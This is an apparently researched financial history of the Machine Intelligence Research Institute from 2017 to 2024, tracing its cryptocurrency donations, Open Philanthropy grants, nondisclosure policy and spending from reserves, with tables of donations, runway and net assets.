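MIRI's next fundraiser, in December 2018, came after cryptocurrency prices had fallen. *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives a total of $951,817, with only about 6 per cent from holders of cryptocurrency, and attributes the drop in their share to lower prices. They gave about $57,000, down from $1.65 million a year earlier. Other donors gave about $895,000, slightly more than the $850,000 of 2017.

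This comparison is imperfect because more than a third of the 2018 total was matching money, while the largest match of 2017 came in cryptocurrency. Ordinary donors may therefore have given somewhat less in 2018 than these totals suggest. But that can't explain a fall of more than 95 per cent in donations from cryptocurrency holders, which was very probably due mainly to prices.

In 2017 MIRI gained several new donors whose ability to give depended on cryptocurrency prices. Some held mainly bitcoin and others mainly Ether, but the two currencies rose and fell together. These donors made MIRI less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of its research, but they also tied more of its funding to the cryptocurrency market.

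### MIRI's accounts for 2017

MIRI reported $5,846,451 in contributions on its 2017 tax return, according to ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of charities' tax filings. MIRI's own announcements account for nearly all of this. By 1 December it had raised around $3.16 million for the year, including the May gift and Open Philanthropy's first instalment. The fundraiser brought the total to $5.66 million, about $180,000 less than the amount on the tax return.

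| Source of 2017 contributions | Amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency, May | 1.01 | 17% |
| Cryptocurrency, December fundraiser | 1.65 | 28% |
| Open Philanthropy, first instalment | 1.25 | 21% |
| Other December fundraiser donations | 0.85 | 15% |
| Other donations before December | 0.90 | 15% |
| Difference from the tax return | 0.18 | 3% |

The small difference may be money for AI Impacts, a separate research group that MIRI housed. MIRI left that money out of its fundraising count for 2018 and may have done the same in 2017.

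MIRI's known cryptocurrency income in 2017 was about $2.66 million, or 46 per cent of contributions. The true figure may be higher, because some of the smaller donations before December could also have been in cryptocurrency. The known amount was more than twice what Open Philanthropy paid that year, but Open Philanthropy had committed $3.75 million in total. MIRI evidently counted only the first instalment as 2017 income, since the full grant would have pushed contributions above $8 million.

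MIRI spent $2.12 million in 2017, near the bottom of the range it had forecast in April. Staff turnover had left it with fewer additional researchers than budgeted. Donations other than cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy's grant came to about $1.9 million, nearly enough to cover the year's costs. Most of the new money went into reserves. Net assets rose from $3.10 million to $7.65 million, and all but $39,000 of this was unrestricted.

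MIRI may have kept some of its cryptocurrency. Its net assets grew by $4.54 million in 2017, about $730,000 more than its surplus (revenue minus spending). The most likely explanation is that investments it hadn't sold rose in value, and few investments rose as much as cryptocurrency that year. In 2018 the gap reversed, and net assets grew by about $790,000 less than the surplus. If unsold coins caused both gaps, MIRI gained from keeping them in 2017 and then lost about as much when prices fell.

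### Could MIRI have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy?

On 1 December, MIRI expected to have about $2.6 million at the start of 2019 if it received no further donations. That figure included the May gift and two instalments from Open Philanthropy. Under MIRI's one-third rule, the $850,000 in ordinary December donations implied about $2.55 million from such donors by the start of 2019. The December cryptocurrency donations added $1.65 million, for a total of roughly $6.8 million, which would last about 23 months at $3.5 million a year.

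The table shows the same calculation without Open Philanthropy's two instalments ($2.5 million), without the cryptocurrency gifts ($2.66 million), and without either. The calculation assumes that MIRI carries out its hiring plan in every case and that its other donors don't change what they give.

| Expected runway at the start of 2019 | With Open Philanthropy | Without Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
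| With the cryptocurrency gifts | 23 months | 15 months |
| Without the cryptocurrency gifts | 14 months | 6 months |

MIRI could have completed the plan with either source alone and still had about as much runway as in 2016. If it had received neither, it would have had six months of runway left and would almost certainly have hired fewer people. The cryptocurrency gifts were therefore large enough to replace Open Philanthropy's funding until the end of 2018. After that, Open Philanthropy was the stronger source because it still had a third instalment to pay, while the cryptocurrency donors had promised nothing.

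The unexpectedly large donations of 2017 made MIRI more willing to spend. MIRI (2018) described the changes in its next fundraising appeal. It spent more on workshops about AI risk for computer scientists, holding eight in 2018, which led to one full-time hire and about ten promising candidates. It ran a larger summer internship programme. It also offered senior engineers more competitive salaries and raised the pay of existing staff, some of whom had asked for low salaries to save MIRI money. It worried less about price when looking for a new office.

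As a result, MIRI expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018, the amount it had forecast for 2019. Recruitment was slower, and MIRI's research staff had grown by two by late November 2018, but it still thought it could reach its goal of ten by the end of 2019.

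## 2018 to 2020: undisclosed research and growing reliance on Open Philanthropy

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (November 2018), Soares explained that MIRI wanted its new engineers for lines of research that he, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had come up with, which needed programmers as well as mathematicians.

Most modern AI relies on gradient descent, a method that gradually adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. The finished network can work very well even though nobody can tell from the numbers how it reaches its answers. Soares hoped to find a different method that would be about as widely applicable and that people could understand from the start, though he conceded that the new algorithms wouldn't be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI's researchers would also look for parts of thinking that they could make fully transparent, and run software experiments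 on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet modeled in code. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

The new research had the same purpose as agent foundations, which Soares called "deconfusion". His example was a ten-year-old thinking about infinity. If infinity plus 8 is still infinity, the child may try subtracting infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 = 0. People who have studied modern mathematics don't get stuck there, because mathematicians have worked out better concepts. Soares thought everyone, himself included, was still similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI system at a goal. Agent foundations researchers had used mainly proofs to resolve such confusions, and the new work added software. He warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new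 work either.

Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of this research about three years earlier, so the cryptocurrency gifts didn't prompt it, but they affected how much of it MIRI could do. Soares wrote that MIRI's recent financial success allowed it to pursue the new directions "in addition to the old".

### The decision not to publish

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), this was the most extreme response its reporters had yet seen to worries about openness in potentially dangerous research.

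One of Soares's reasons was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. His example of a safe discovery was interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound for a calculation instead of one approximate number. It makes errors visible but doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. He contrasted this with probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

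He also reported that he and his colleagues tended to flinch away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. They thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from it.

The argument about dangerous discoveries is somewhat persuasive, but only if the research succeeds. The claim about thinking more freely is based on what MIRI's researchers said about themselves. By keeping its research secret, MIRI also withheld much of the evidence outsiders could have used to check either claim, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers had already found its published papers hard to judge.

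Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less scientific feedback, find it harder to recruit, and have more trouble raising money from donors who couldn't see its work. He wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. The policy now seemed workable to him, partly because MIRI no longer saw outreach as its strength and partly because funding was less of a constraint.

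This is unusually direct evidence that money changed how MIRI worked. MIRI received about $3.8 million in cryptocurrency and $2.65 million from Open Philanthropy over 2017 and 2018, so the cryptocurrency probably did more to relieve the bottleneck.

### Agent foundations in public

MIRI continued to publish some of its agent foundations research. Its biggest publication of 2018, according to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), was *Embedded Agency*, by Garrabrant and Demski. They presented the problems that Garrabrant had listed a year earlier as parts of a single difficulty. A robot's computer is part of the world the robot has to predict, and is far too small to hold a complete model of that world. Standard theories of rational choice give little guidance about this situation because they mostly assume that an agent is separate from its world, as a chess program is separate from the game it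 plays.

Early in 2018, Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area of this research, and he later scored the published results. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Research area | Predicted | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent should make decisions | 3 | 2 |
| How it should model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How to hand over tasks safely | 2 | 1 |
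| How to stop parts of a system pursuing their own goals | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five areas fell short of Garrabrant's predictions and none exceeded them. MIRI warned that the scores didn't measure its overall progress, because more of its research had stayed private than he had expected. That may be right, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the research was going slowly or just wasn't being published.

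*Risks from Learned Optimization*, published in 2019 by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, discussed how a trained system might pursue goals other than the ones its designers trained it for. MIRI reported that Garrabrant considered it about as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the main difficulties of alignment. Hubinger had been a research intern at MIRI, and the 2017 donations had paid for a larger internship programme. The donations may therefore have helped produce the paper, although MIRI might have taken him on anyway.

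### Fundraising after the fall in cryptocurrency prices

MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12 per cent less than in 2017. Cryptocurrency donations fell by about $1.2 million, to 23 per cent of the total. MIRI put their 2017 share at 42 per cent, slightly less than the 46 per cent implied by its announcements that year.

Most of the cryptocurrency donated to MIRI in 2018 came from one person. MIRI's *September 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced a surprise gift of $1.02 million from "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", the largest the institute had received from an individual.

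The investor lived in Canada and gave through a fund that the charity Rethink Charity Forward had set up for Canadian supporters. The fund probably sent MIRI cash, which would explain why the gift doesn't appear among the noncash gifts on MIRI's 2018 tax return. The rest of the year's cryptocurrency donations came to only about $150,000.

This gift came over the summer, after Ether had fallen by more than half from its January peak of about $1,400. But anyone who had bought Ether at $8 at the start of 2017 still had an enormous gain.

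MIRI's year-end fundraisers allow a rough test of whether donations followed cryptocurrency prices. In 2018 MIRI wanted to raise enough during the year to cover its spending in 2019. It had raised $4.3 million by late November and expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, so its main target was $500,000. Its higher target was $1.2 million, because faster hiring could raise spending to $5.5 million. In 2019 it aimed for $1 million, which would have left it with reserves of 15 to 18 months. The prices in the table are approximate.

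| Fundraiser | Raised | Donors | From cryptocurrency | Ether, 31 December | Bitcoin, 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | $1.65 million | $750 | $14,000 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | $57,000 | $130 | $3,700 |
| 2019 | $601,120 | 259 | Not published | $130 | $7,200 |

Cryptocurrency donations fell much further than prices did between the first two fundraisers. If donors had given as many coins in 2018 as in 2017, the coins would have been worth roughly $290,000 to $440,000, depending on the mix of Ether and bitcoin. MIRI received about $57,000 from cryptocurrency holders, so they must have given far fewer coins. Some donors later told MIRI that they were waiting for a better Ether price before giving again. The Tor Project, a nonprofit that makes software for private browsing, also received far fewer bitcoin donations in 2018 and thought the lower price was the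 most likely reason.

The link did not hold in 2019. Ether ended the year at about the same price as it had in 2018, and bitcoin nearly doubled, but MIRI's fundraiser brought in $351,000 less than the year before. A fall in cryptocurrency donations can explain at most $57,000 of that drop, because holders gave only that much in 2018. The loss of matching money probably mattered more. A match organised by poker players had added $229,000 in 2018, and MIRI had no equivalent in 2019.

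The decision not to publish probably cost MIRI some money too. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported that several donors disagreed with the policy or felt they could no longer judge whether MIRI was worth supporting. It also listed a change in US tax law, MIRI's own growth and chance as possible factors, but MIRI didn't know how much each had contributed. Its fundraiser results often depended on one to four large donors, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

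Some of the money from other sources wasn't fully independent of Open Philanthropy's staff. In August 2018 MIRI received $488,994 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools the gifts of many donors. According to EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, decided on the grant.

### Open Philanthropy's grants of 2019 and 2020

MIRI's spending rose while its fundraisers raised less. It spent $3.75 million in 2018, nearly $1 million more than it had planned a year earlier. This included about $300,000 to secure, renovate and furnish a new office, and about $170,000 for nine interns. In 2019 it spent around $6 million. By December 2019 it had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth, starting in February, would bring the team to 20. It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

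Open Philanthropy paid for much of this growth. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,652,500 over two years, a figure that includes money it added in November. A year later it recommended $7,703,750, also over two years, which was MIRI's largest grant up to then. MIRI was still due about $1.06 million from the 2019 grant, so its average income from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021 would be:

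($7.70 million + $1.06 million) ÷ 2 = $4.38 million a year

MIRI expected this to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budget for the two years. The table compares Open Philanthropy's payments with MIRI's spending. The 2019 figure includes the last instalment of the 2017 grant, on the assumption that MIRI received it that year.

| Year | From Open Philanthropy ($ million) | MIRI's spending ($ million) | Payments as a share of spending |
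|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.40 | 3.75 | 37% |
| 2019 | 2.84 | 6.0 | 47% |
| 2020 | 4.38 | 7.7 | 57% |

By 2020 Open Philanthropy had exceeded its usual limit of providing half of an organisation's funding. It didn't explain why on its page about that year's grant to MIRI.

As a result, MIRI was much more exposed to losing Open Philanthropy's support. At the end of 2017, its net assets could have replaced Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year for six years. At the start of 2020, its reserves of about $8 to $9 million could have replaced Open Philanthropy's $4.38 million a year for only about two years. The two-year estimate assumes that other donors would cover the rest of the budget, but the roughly $2 million they gave in 2020 was not enough to do so. Without Open Philanthropy, the reserves would have lasted closer to 18 months.

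### How the committee set the amounts

On its pages about both grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before. It hadn't become noticeably more enthusiastic about MIRI's research, but it now used a different process to set the amounts.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers. The committee decided how much to give some of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Members read material from the organisations and met to discuss them. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, and could propose saving part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to set the final grants. The committee also set grants totalling $7.5 million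 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations.

An average can produce a large grant even when most members are sceptical. Suppose three of five members would give an organisation $1 million and the other two would give it $6 million. A majority vote would produce $1 million, but the average is:

(3 × $1 million + 2 × $6 million) ÷ 5 = $3 million

Open Philanthropy averaged members' votes rather than deciding by majority or consensus to leave room for individual judgment, which suited its willingness to back long shots. It didn't publish the votes on MIRI, so outsiders don't know whether a few enthusiasts raised the average or most members favoured a large grant.

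The committee may also have raised the grants because MIRI had grown, while keeping the same moderate opinion of its research. The members considered how much more money each organisation could use, and MIRI's budget had more than tripled since 2017.

The committee had drawbacks as a check on quality. Open Philanthropy created it partly because Open Philanthropy didn't understand these organisations well enough to oversee them satisfactorily, and it warned that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to MIRI after months of study and a long published assessment. In 2020 it gave more than fifteen times as much with a few sentences of explanation, when most of MIRI's new research was private, so donors would have been wrong to treat the larger grant as a better review of that research.

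### Ben Delo's withdrawn contribution

Part of the 2020 grant was originally going to come from a cryptocurrency fortune. Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, announced that Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, would initially provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to distribute. When MIRI announced the grant, it credited $1.46 million, or 19 per cent of it, to this partnership.

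The partnership ended because the US Department of Justice criminally charged Delo and another BitMEX founder, Arthur Hayes, with wilfully failing to put anti-money-laundering controls in place at the company. Both men pleaded guilty in 2022. Delo agreed to pay a $10 million fine and received 30 months of probation (Blockworks, *BitMEX Co-Founder Delo Gets 30 Months Probation, Avoids Jail Time*). Donald Trump later pardoned him (El Periódico, *Quién es Ben Delo, el multimillonario indultado por Trump*, 2026).

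In an update to Karnofsky's announcement, Open Philanthropy said that it had dropped the partnership with Delo after the charges and never received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for everything Open Philanthropy had expected him to fund. MIRI told its readers only that "other funders" had provided the money and that the size of its grant had not changed.

Good Ventures' entry for the award, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, lists only $6,243,750, which is $1,460,000 less than the full grant. Adding up MIRI's funding from Good Ventures' list therefore gives too low a total.

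Even if Delo's money had arrived, it would have done little for MIRI's independence, because Open Philanthropy would still have decided whether MIRI got it. The arrangement did protect MIRI from Delo's legal troubles. If he had promised the $1.46 million directly to MIRI and then withdrawn, MIRI would have had to replace the money itself, and it was enough to cover more than two months of spending.

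### The end of the new research push

In December 2019 Soares reported that the private research was making steady progress, though more slowly than he had expected, and he hoped for exciting results reasonably soon. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus.

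Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. The slow pace was part of the reason for stopping, because he believed researchers had to solve alignment before anyone built an AI system with general, human-like abilities. Soares and some of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff members kept trying to rescue the project. Others moved to different experiments or left MIRI.

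Because the research was private, outsiders mostly had to take Soares's word that it had been promising and then that it had failed. To its credit, MIRI announced the failure itself when few other people could have discovered it.

MIRI continued to publish research on agent foundations, and it considered two frameworks its most interesting published work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, so a researcher can divide the same physical situation into agent and environment in several ways. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns a reasoner whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one, a case that ordinary probability theory handles badly.

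MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled and it had already received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy had provided about 69 per cent of the year's income, so MIRI depended heavily on its next decision. But the grant was for general support, which meant MIRI could abandon its main project and keep the money.

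MIRI began searching for a new strategy when its spending was at its highest. In December 2020 it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the COVID-19 pandemic. The final figure was about $7.7 million.

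## 2021: the MakerDAO and Ether gifts

In 2020, MIRI depended on Open Philanthropy for more than two thirds of its income. On 13 May 2021, it announced two cryptocurrency gifts worth a total of $19.97 million, enough to cover nearly three years of spending.

Most of this came from an anonymous investor, whom MIRI identified as the person who had given it $1.01 million in Ether in 2017. This time the investor gave 3,001 MKR, the token of a lending project called MakerDAO, and MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The rest came from Buterin, who gave 1,050 Ether, worth $4,378,159, on 12 May. MIRI had not expected this gift, which was almost the same number of coins as he gave in December 2017 but worth nearly six times as much.

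MakerDAO runs on the Ethereum network and lends Dai, a stablecoin meant to stay worth one dollar. A borrower locks up cryptocurrency worth more than the loan, for example $150 of Ether for $100 of Dai. If the Ether loses too much value, MakerDAO's software sells it to recover the loan. People who hold MKR vote on the rules, such as which coins to accept as security and how much interest to charge. When the project made enough profit, it bought back MKR and destroyed it, which tended to raise the price. It covered losses beyond its reserves by creating and selling more MKR, which tended to lower the price. MKR was therefore a little like shares in a bank that lends almost entirely against cryptocurrency, and a crash in Ether was likely to lower its price too.

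### Selling or holding

MIRI received about $5,196 for each MKR, and Buterin's Ether was worth about $4,170 a coin. At the start of 2021, MKR had traded at roughly $600 and Ether at roughly $730. Within two weeks of Buterin's gift, Ether had lost about half its value.

The table shows what the coins would have been worth if MIRI had kept them all. It uses approximate market prices for dates after May 2021.

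| Date | MKR price | 3,001 MKR ($ million) | Ether price | 1,050 Ether ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $5,196 | 15.59 | $4,170 | 4.38 | 19.97 |
| 31 December 2021 | $2,300 | 6.90 | $3,700 | 3.89 | 10.79 |
| 31 December 2022 | $500 | 1.50 | $1,200 | 1.26 | 2.76 |
| 31 December 2024 | $1,500 | 4.50 | $3,300 | 3.47 | 7.97 |

If MIRI had kept the coins, they would have lost 86 per cent of their value by the end of 2022, and the remaining $2.76 million would have paid for about six months of work. Two years later, the coins would still have been worth 60 per cent less than in May 2021.

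Few charities would keep everything for years, so suppose instead that MIRI had sold just enough MKR each December to raise $2.5 million. In 2021, at $2,300 per token, it would have sold about 1,087 tokens and kept 1,914. In 2022 the remaining tokens would have sold for only $957,000. MIRI would have run out of MKR in the second year and raised about $3.5 million in total, compared with the $15.6 million it actually received from selling the gift.

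MIRI couldn't have known this in May 2021, and the decision to sell the Ether was closer than it looks in the table. Ether reached about $4,800 in November 2021, so with perfect timing MIRI could have made about $660,000 more. But MIRI had good reason to sell even without a forecast. It paid its staff in dollars, and keeping the coins would have tied its reserves to the same market as several of its largest donors. Another $20 million would also have been less useful to MIRI than the first $20 million, because it had no plan that needed the money.

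MIRI hadn't always been so cautious. It kept some of McCaleb's XRP as an investment in 2014 and probably lost money on it.

### Traces of the sale in the accounts

The MKR seems to have lost about 3 per cent of its value before MIRI sold it. At the end of 2022, MIRI still held $11,085,297 that it could spend only in later years, according to its *Independent Auditor's Report* for 2023. If it had already released $2.5 million for each of 2021 and 2022, it must have first recorded the gift at $16,085,297, which is $492,468 more than the sale raised. MIRI reported a loss of $495,133 on everything it sold in 2021, according to its tax return for that year, as compiled by ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. The two figures are so close that the MKR very probably explains nearly all of the loss.

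MIRI must have sold Buterin's Ether in 2021, because it had no Ether left at the end of 2022 and its cryptocurrency sales in 2022 brought in only $6,712. Its other sales in 2021 produced almost no net gain or loss, which suggests that it sold his coins for about what they were worth when it received them.

MIRI has kept very little cryptocurrency since. At the end of 2023 it held $126,085, all in lumens, the currency of McCaleb's Stellar network. That was about 0.6 per cent of its total assets.

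The accounts understated the holding because MIRI recorded cryptocurrency at its original cost rather than its market price. At the start of 2025 it adopted a new accounting rule and raised the recorded value by $201,261, to about $327,000, which was still only 2 per cent of its assets. By the end of the year the lumens had fallen 40 per cent, to $196,383, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. MIRI also received $118,510 in new cryptocurrency donations that year and promptly sold nearly all of them, at a loss of $751, or less than one per cent.

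MIRI still took some market risk with the proceeds. At the end of 2021 it had $17.2 million in cash and roughly $12 million in shares. The shares lost about a fifth of their value in 2022, while the donated coins would have lost about three quarters.

### The spending restriction

The anonymous investor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the MKR gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The table compares these amounts with MIRI's spending, using its tax returns for the first four years and its audited accounts for 2025.

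| Year | MIRI's spending ($ million) | Available from the gift ($ million) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.81 | 2.50 | 37% |
| 2022 | 5.33 | 2.50 | 47% |
| 2023 | 6.88 | 2.50 | 36% |
| 2024 | 6.51 | 2.50 | 38% |
| 2025 | 7.66 | 5.59 | 73% |

For MIRI, this worked like a five-year grant that nobody could cancel. MIRI already had the money and would keep it even if the investor lost interest or went bankrupt, or the price of MKR collapsed. The $2.5 million a year could replace 57 per cent of what Open Philanthropy had been paying, which averaged $4.38 million a year and depended on a new decision every two years.

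The investor restricted when MIRI could spend the gift but not what it could spend it on. That freedom mattered in 2021 because MIRI was looking for a new strategy and would have had little use for money reserved for the research it had just given up.

The usual drawback of a time restriction is that the charity can't use the money in an emergency or for a sudden opportunity. This drawback is greater for an organisation that thinks it is running out of time, as MIRI did. The investor had reserved more than a third of the gift for 2025. If MIRI had found a promising plan in 2021 that needed $15 million immediately, it couldn't have used most of the MKR money for it.

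The cap doesn't seem to have limited MIRI's spending, since MIRI had plenty of other money that it was choosing to save. It began 2023 with $12.2 million in unrestricted net assets and could use another $2.5 million of the gift that year, but it spent less than half of the total. The position was much the same a year later.

MIRI didn't publish the investor's reasons for the restriction. Charities often expand after a windfall and then can't afford their new size, so the investor may have wanted to slow MIRI's growth to help it survive until 2025. MIRI's annual spending had grown from $2.1 million to $7.7 million in the three years after the first large cryptocurrency gifts.

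The investor could also have kept the tokens and given MIRI $2.5 million a year. The investor could then have stopped if MIRI did something foolish, but MIRI would have depended on one person's continuing approval and on the price of MKR. By the end of 2022 the investor's 3,001 tokens would have been worth $1.5 million, less than one year's instalment. By giving everything at once, the investor kept control only over how fast MIRI could spend the money.

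### How Buterin came to give

Buterin's gift began with a publicity stunt in which the creators of three dog-themed joke currencies, Shiba Inu, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, sent him about half of each currency's supply without being asked. They may have wanted some of his credibility, according to Stockhead's *Buterin recounts 'insanely crazy' Shiba Inu story*. An earlier project had sent him $50,000 worth of its tokens, and its fans then pointed to his wallet as proof that he supported it. He publicly sold those tokens as soon as he noticed.

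The Shiba Inu tokens were harder to sell because they had gone to Buterin's cold wallet, whose secret key was kept off any computer connected to the internet. He described the setup on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2021. He had split the key into two numbers, each written on a piece of paper. He kept one and the other was in Canada, where pandemic travel restrictions prevented him from fetching it. When he realised that the tokens were nominally worth billions of dollars, he called his family, had them read out their number, and added it to his own on a newly bought laptop. Before touching the tokens, he moved his own 325,000 Ether to a new wallet, which took two days of preparation.

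He had no idea how much he could sell the tokens for. At the market price they were worth about $7 billion, but very few people would buy at that price, and he thought selling even $1 million or $10 million worth might crash it. He sold some for Ether, gave the Ether to charities, and gave other charities the tokens themselves. A COVID-19 relief fund for India received the largest and best-known gift of tokens, and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, also received a large one.

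Buterin gave 13,292 Ether to GiveWell, 1,050 to MIRI and 500 to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules. At MIRI's valuation, the three gifts were worth about $62 million, of which MIRI received 7 per cent. Stockhead valued the token sales at $80 million, so the proceeds could have covered all three gifts. Buterin didn't mention MIRI in the interview, but MIRI's Ether very probably came from these sales.

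MIRI was also lucky to receive Ether, which it could sell in a day at close to the quoted price, while the charities that received dog-themed tokens had to find buyers without crashing the market.

Buterin told Fridman that he had acted in a hurry and made many of the donations only a few days before the crash. He said he might have done better with more planning, but might also have missed the opportunity. He had also expected the charities to raise far less from the tokens than they did. The high prices mattered for MIRI because they made tokens Buterin had never asked for worth the trouble of selling, and made the 1,050 Ether worth more than $4 million.

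### Did effective altruists persuade him?

Some people in effective altruism had noticed Buterin's tokens before he sold them. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion*, a later chronology by someone unconnected to those involved, says the first discussion took place in a Facebook group between 7 and 10 May. Greg Colbourn suggested contacting Buterin and asking him to cash out about a billion dollars for effective altruist causes. Luke Cockerham warned against doing this in public, because traders who saw the message would expect a huge sale. Another member wrote to Buterin's father, who was non-committal. Others tried to reach Buterin directly or through people who knew him.

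The evidence that this made any difference is weak. It is mostly that Buterin gave within days of the discussion. But the tokens' prices were also near their peak then and India's COVID-19 emergency was at its worst, and he cited both as reasons for hurrying. He had already sold half of his Dogecoin for charity months earlier. Colbourn wrote, "I'm not sure if we can claim credit", though he thought the group might have had some influence.

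The dates further weaken the case. If Buterin needed two days to prepare and gave the Ether on 12 May, he had probably decided by about 10 May. In the chronology, most of the attempts to reach him fall between 10 and 12 May, too late to have prompted his decision, although the dates are approximate and an early message could have got through. He told Fridman that he had seen more and more people talking about the tokens, and some of them may have been effective altruists.

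Even if someone did persuade him to sell, that wouldn't explain why he chose MIRI. He had already given it about $1 million, so he didn't need anyone to tell him about it.

The wider effective altruism movement is much more likely to have influenced Buterin. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, that he "fully identified" with effective altruism in 2021. He had learned its ideas by reading GiveWell and blogs such as LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had found many of MIRI's earlier supporters. But he didn't share the movement's focus on AI. He described his donations that year as spread widely, with the largest share going to global public health.

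Buterin's gift gave MIRI freedom it could hardly have planned for. He didn't ask for papers or send MIRI's work to reviewers, and MIRI reported no restrictions on the money. The gift happened to almost exactly equal a year of support from Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder. Buterin could make it because strangers had sent him joke tokens, so MIRI couldn't count on another such gift.

### MIRI's largest supporters after May 2021

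Before the two gifts, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI about nine times as much as any other donor. The table ranks MIRI's largest supporters just after the gifts. Most totals come from an edition of MIRI's *Top Contributors* that includes Buterin's 2021 gift, and they count some matching money that donors attracted. The Thiel Foundation's total comes from the April 2026 edition. Neither edition includes anonymous donors, so the totals for those donors are sums of the gifts MIRI announced.

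| Supporter | Total given ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Anonymous investor who gave the MKR | 16.6 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14.76 |
| Vitalik Buterin | 5.41 |
| Thiel Foundation | 1.63 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 1.10 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 1.09 |
| Another anonymous Ethereum investor | 1.0 |
| Jed McCaleb | 0.77 |
| Loren Merritt, a software developer | 0.75 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 0.68 |

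The top of the ranking is the same under both of MIRI's accounts of the anonymous investor. The investor's earlier gift was either the $1.01 million of 2017 or, presumably, the $1.02 million of 2018, and either one brings the investor's total to about $16.6 million.

SFF is missing from the table, although it awarded MIRI $903,000 in 2020. The earlier edition had no separate entry for SFF either, and MIRI may have counted some of SFF's money under Tallinn.

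The three Ethereum donors had now given MIRI a total of about $23 million, more than 1.5 times as much as Open Philanthropy. But nearly all of this came from Buterin and the investor who gave the MKR, and most of it had arrived in a single month.

MIRI reported revenue of $25,558,423 for 2021, more than three times the previous year's. Contributions were slightly higher, at $25,771,321, because the loss on the MKR reduced revenue. The two gifts, at their recorded values, made up 79 per cent of contributions, and everyone else gave $5.3 million. If Open Philanthropy paid $4.38 million again, as its 2020 grant implies, the remaining donors gave about $0.9 million, less than half of what they had given in 2020. Open Philanthropy would then have provided about 17 per cent of the year's contributions, or more than 80 per cent excluding the two gifts.

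## 2021 to 2024: living on reserves while the strategy changed

MIRI ended 2021 with $29.6 million in net assets and no main project. Over the next three years it spent $18.7 million and took in $5.3 million, so it paid for most of its spending from reserves.

The table's figures for revenue, spending and total net assets come from MIRI's tax returns, as compiled by ProPublica. The split between unrestricted and restricted money comes from MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024 and the auditor's report MIRI published for 2023. The last column is net assets divided by that year's spending.

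| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) | Unrestricted ($ million) | Restricted ($ million) | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | about 15.5 | about 14.1 | 52 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 12.18 | 11.58 | 54 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 10.65 | 9.01 | 34 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 8.99 | 6.25 | 28 |

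The split for 2021 is an estimate. It adds back the $2.5 million of the MKR gift that became available in 2022 and assumes that MIRI's other restricted money didn't change that year.

MIRI's reserves shrank by almost $6 million in 2022, but MIRI cut its spending by more than a fifth, so the reserves would have lasted slightly longer at the end of the year than at the start.

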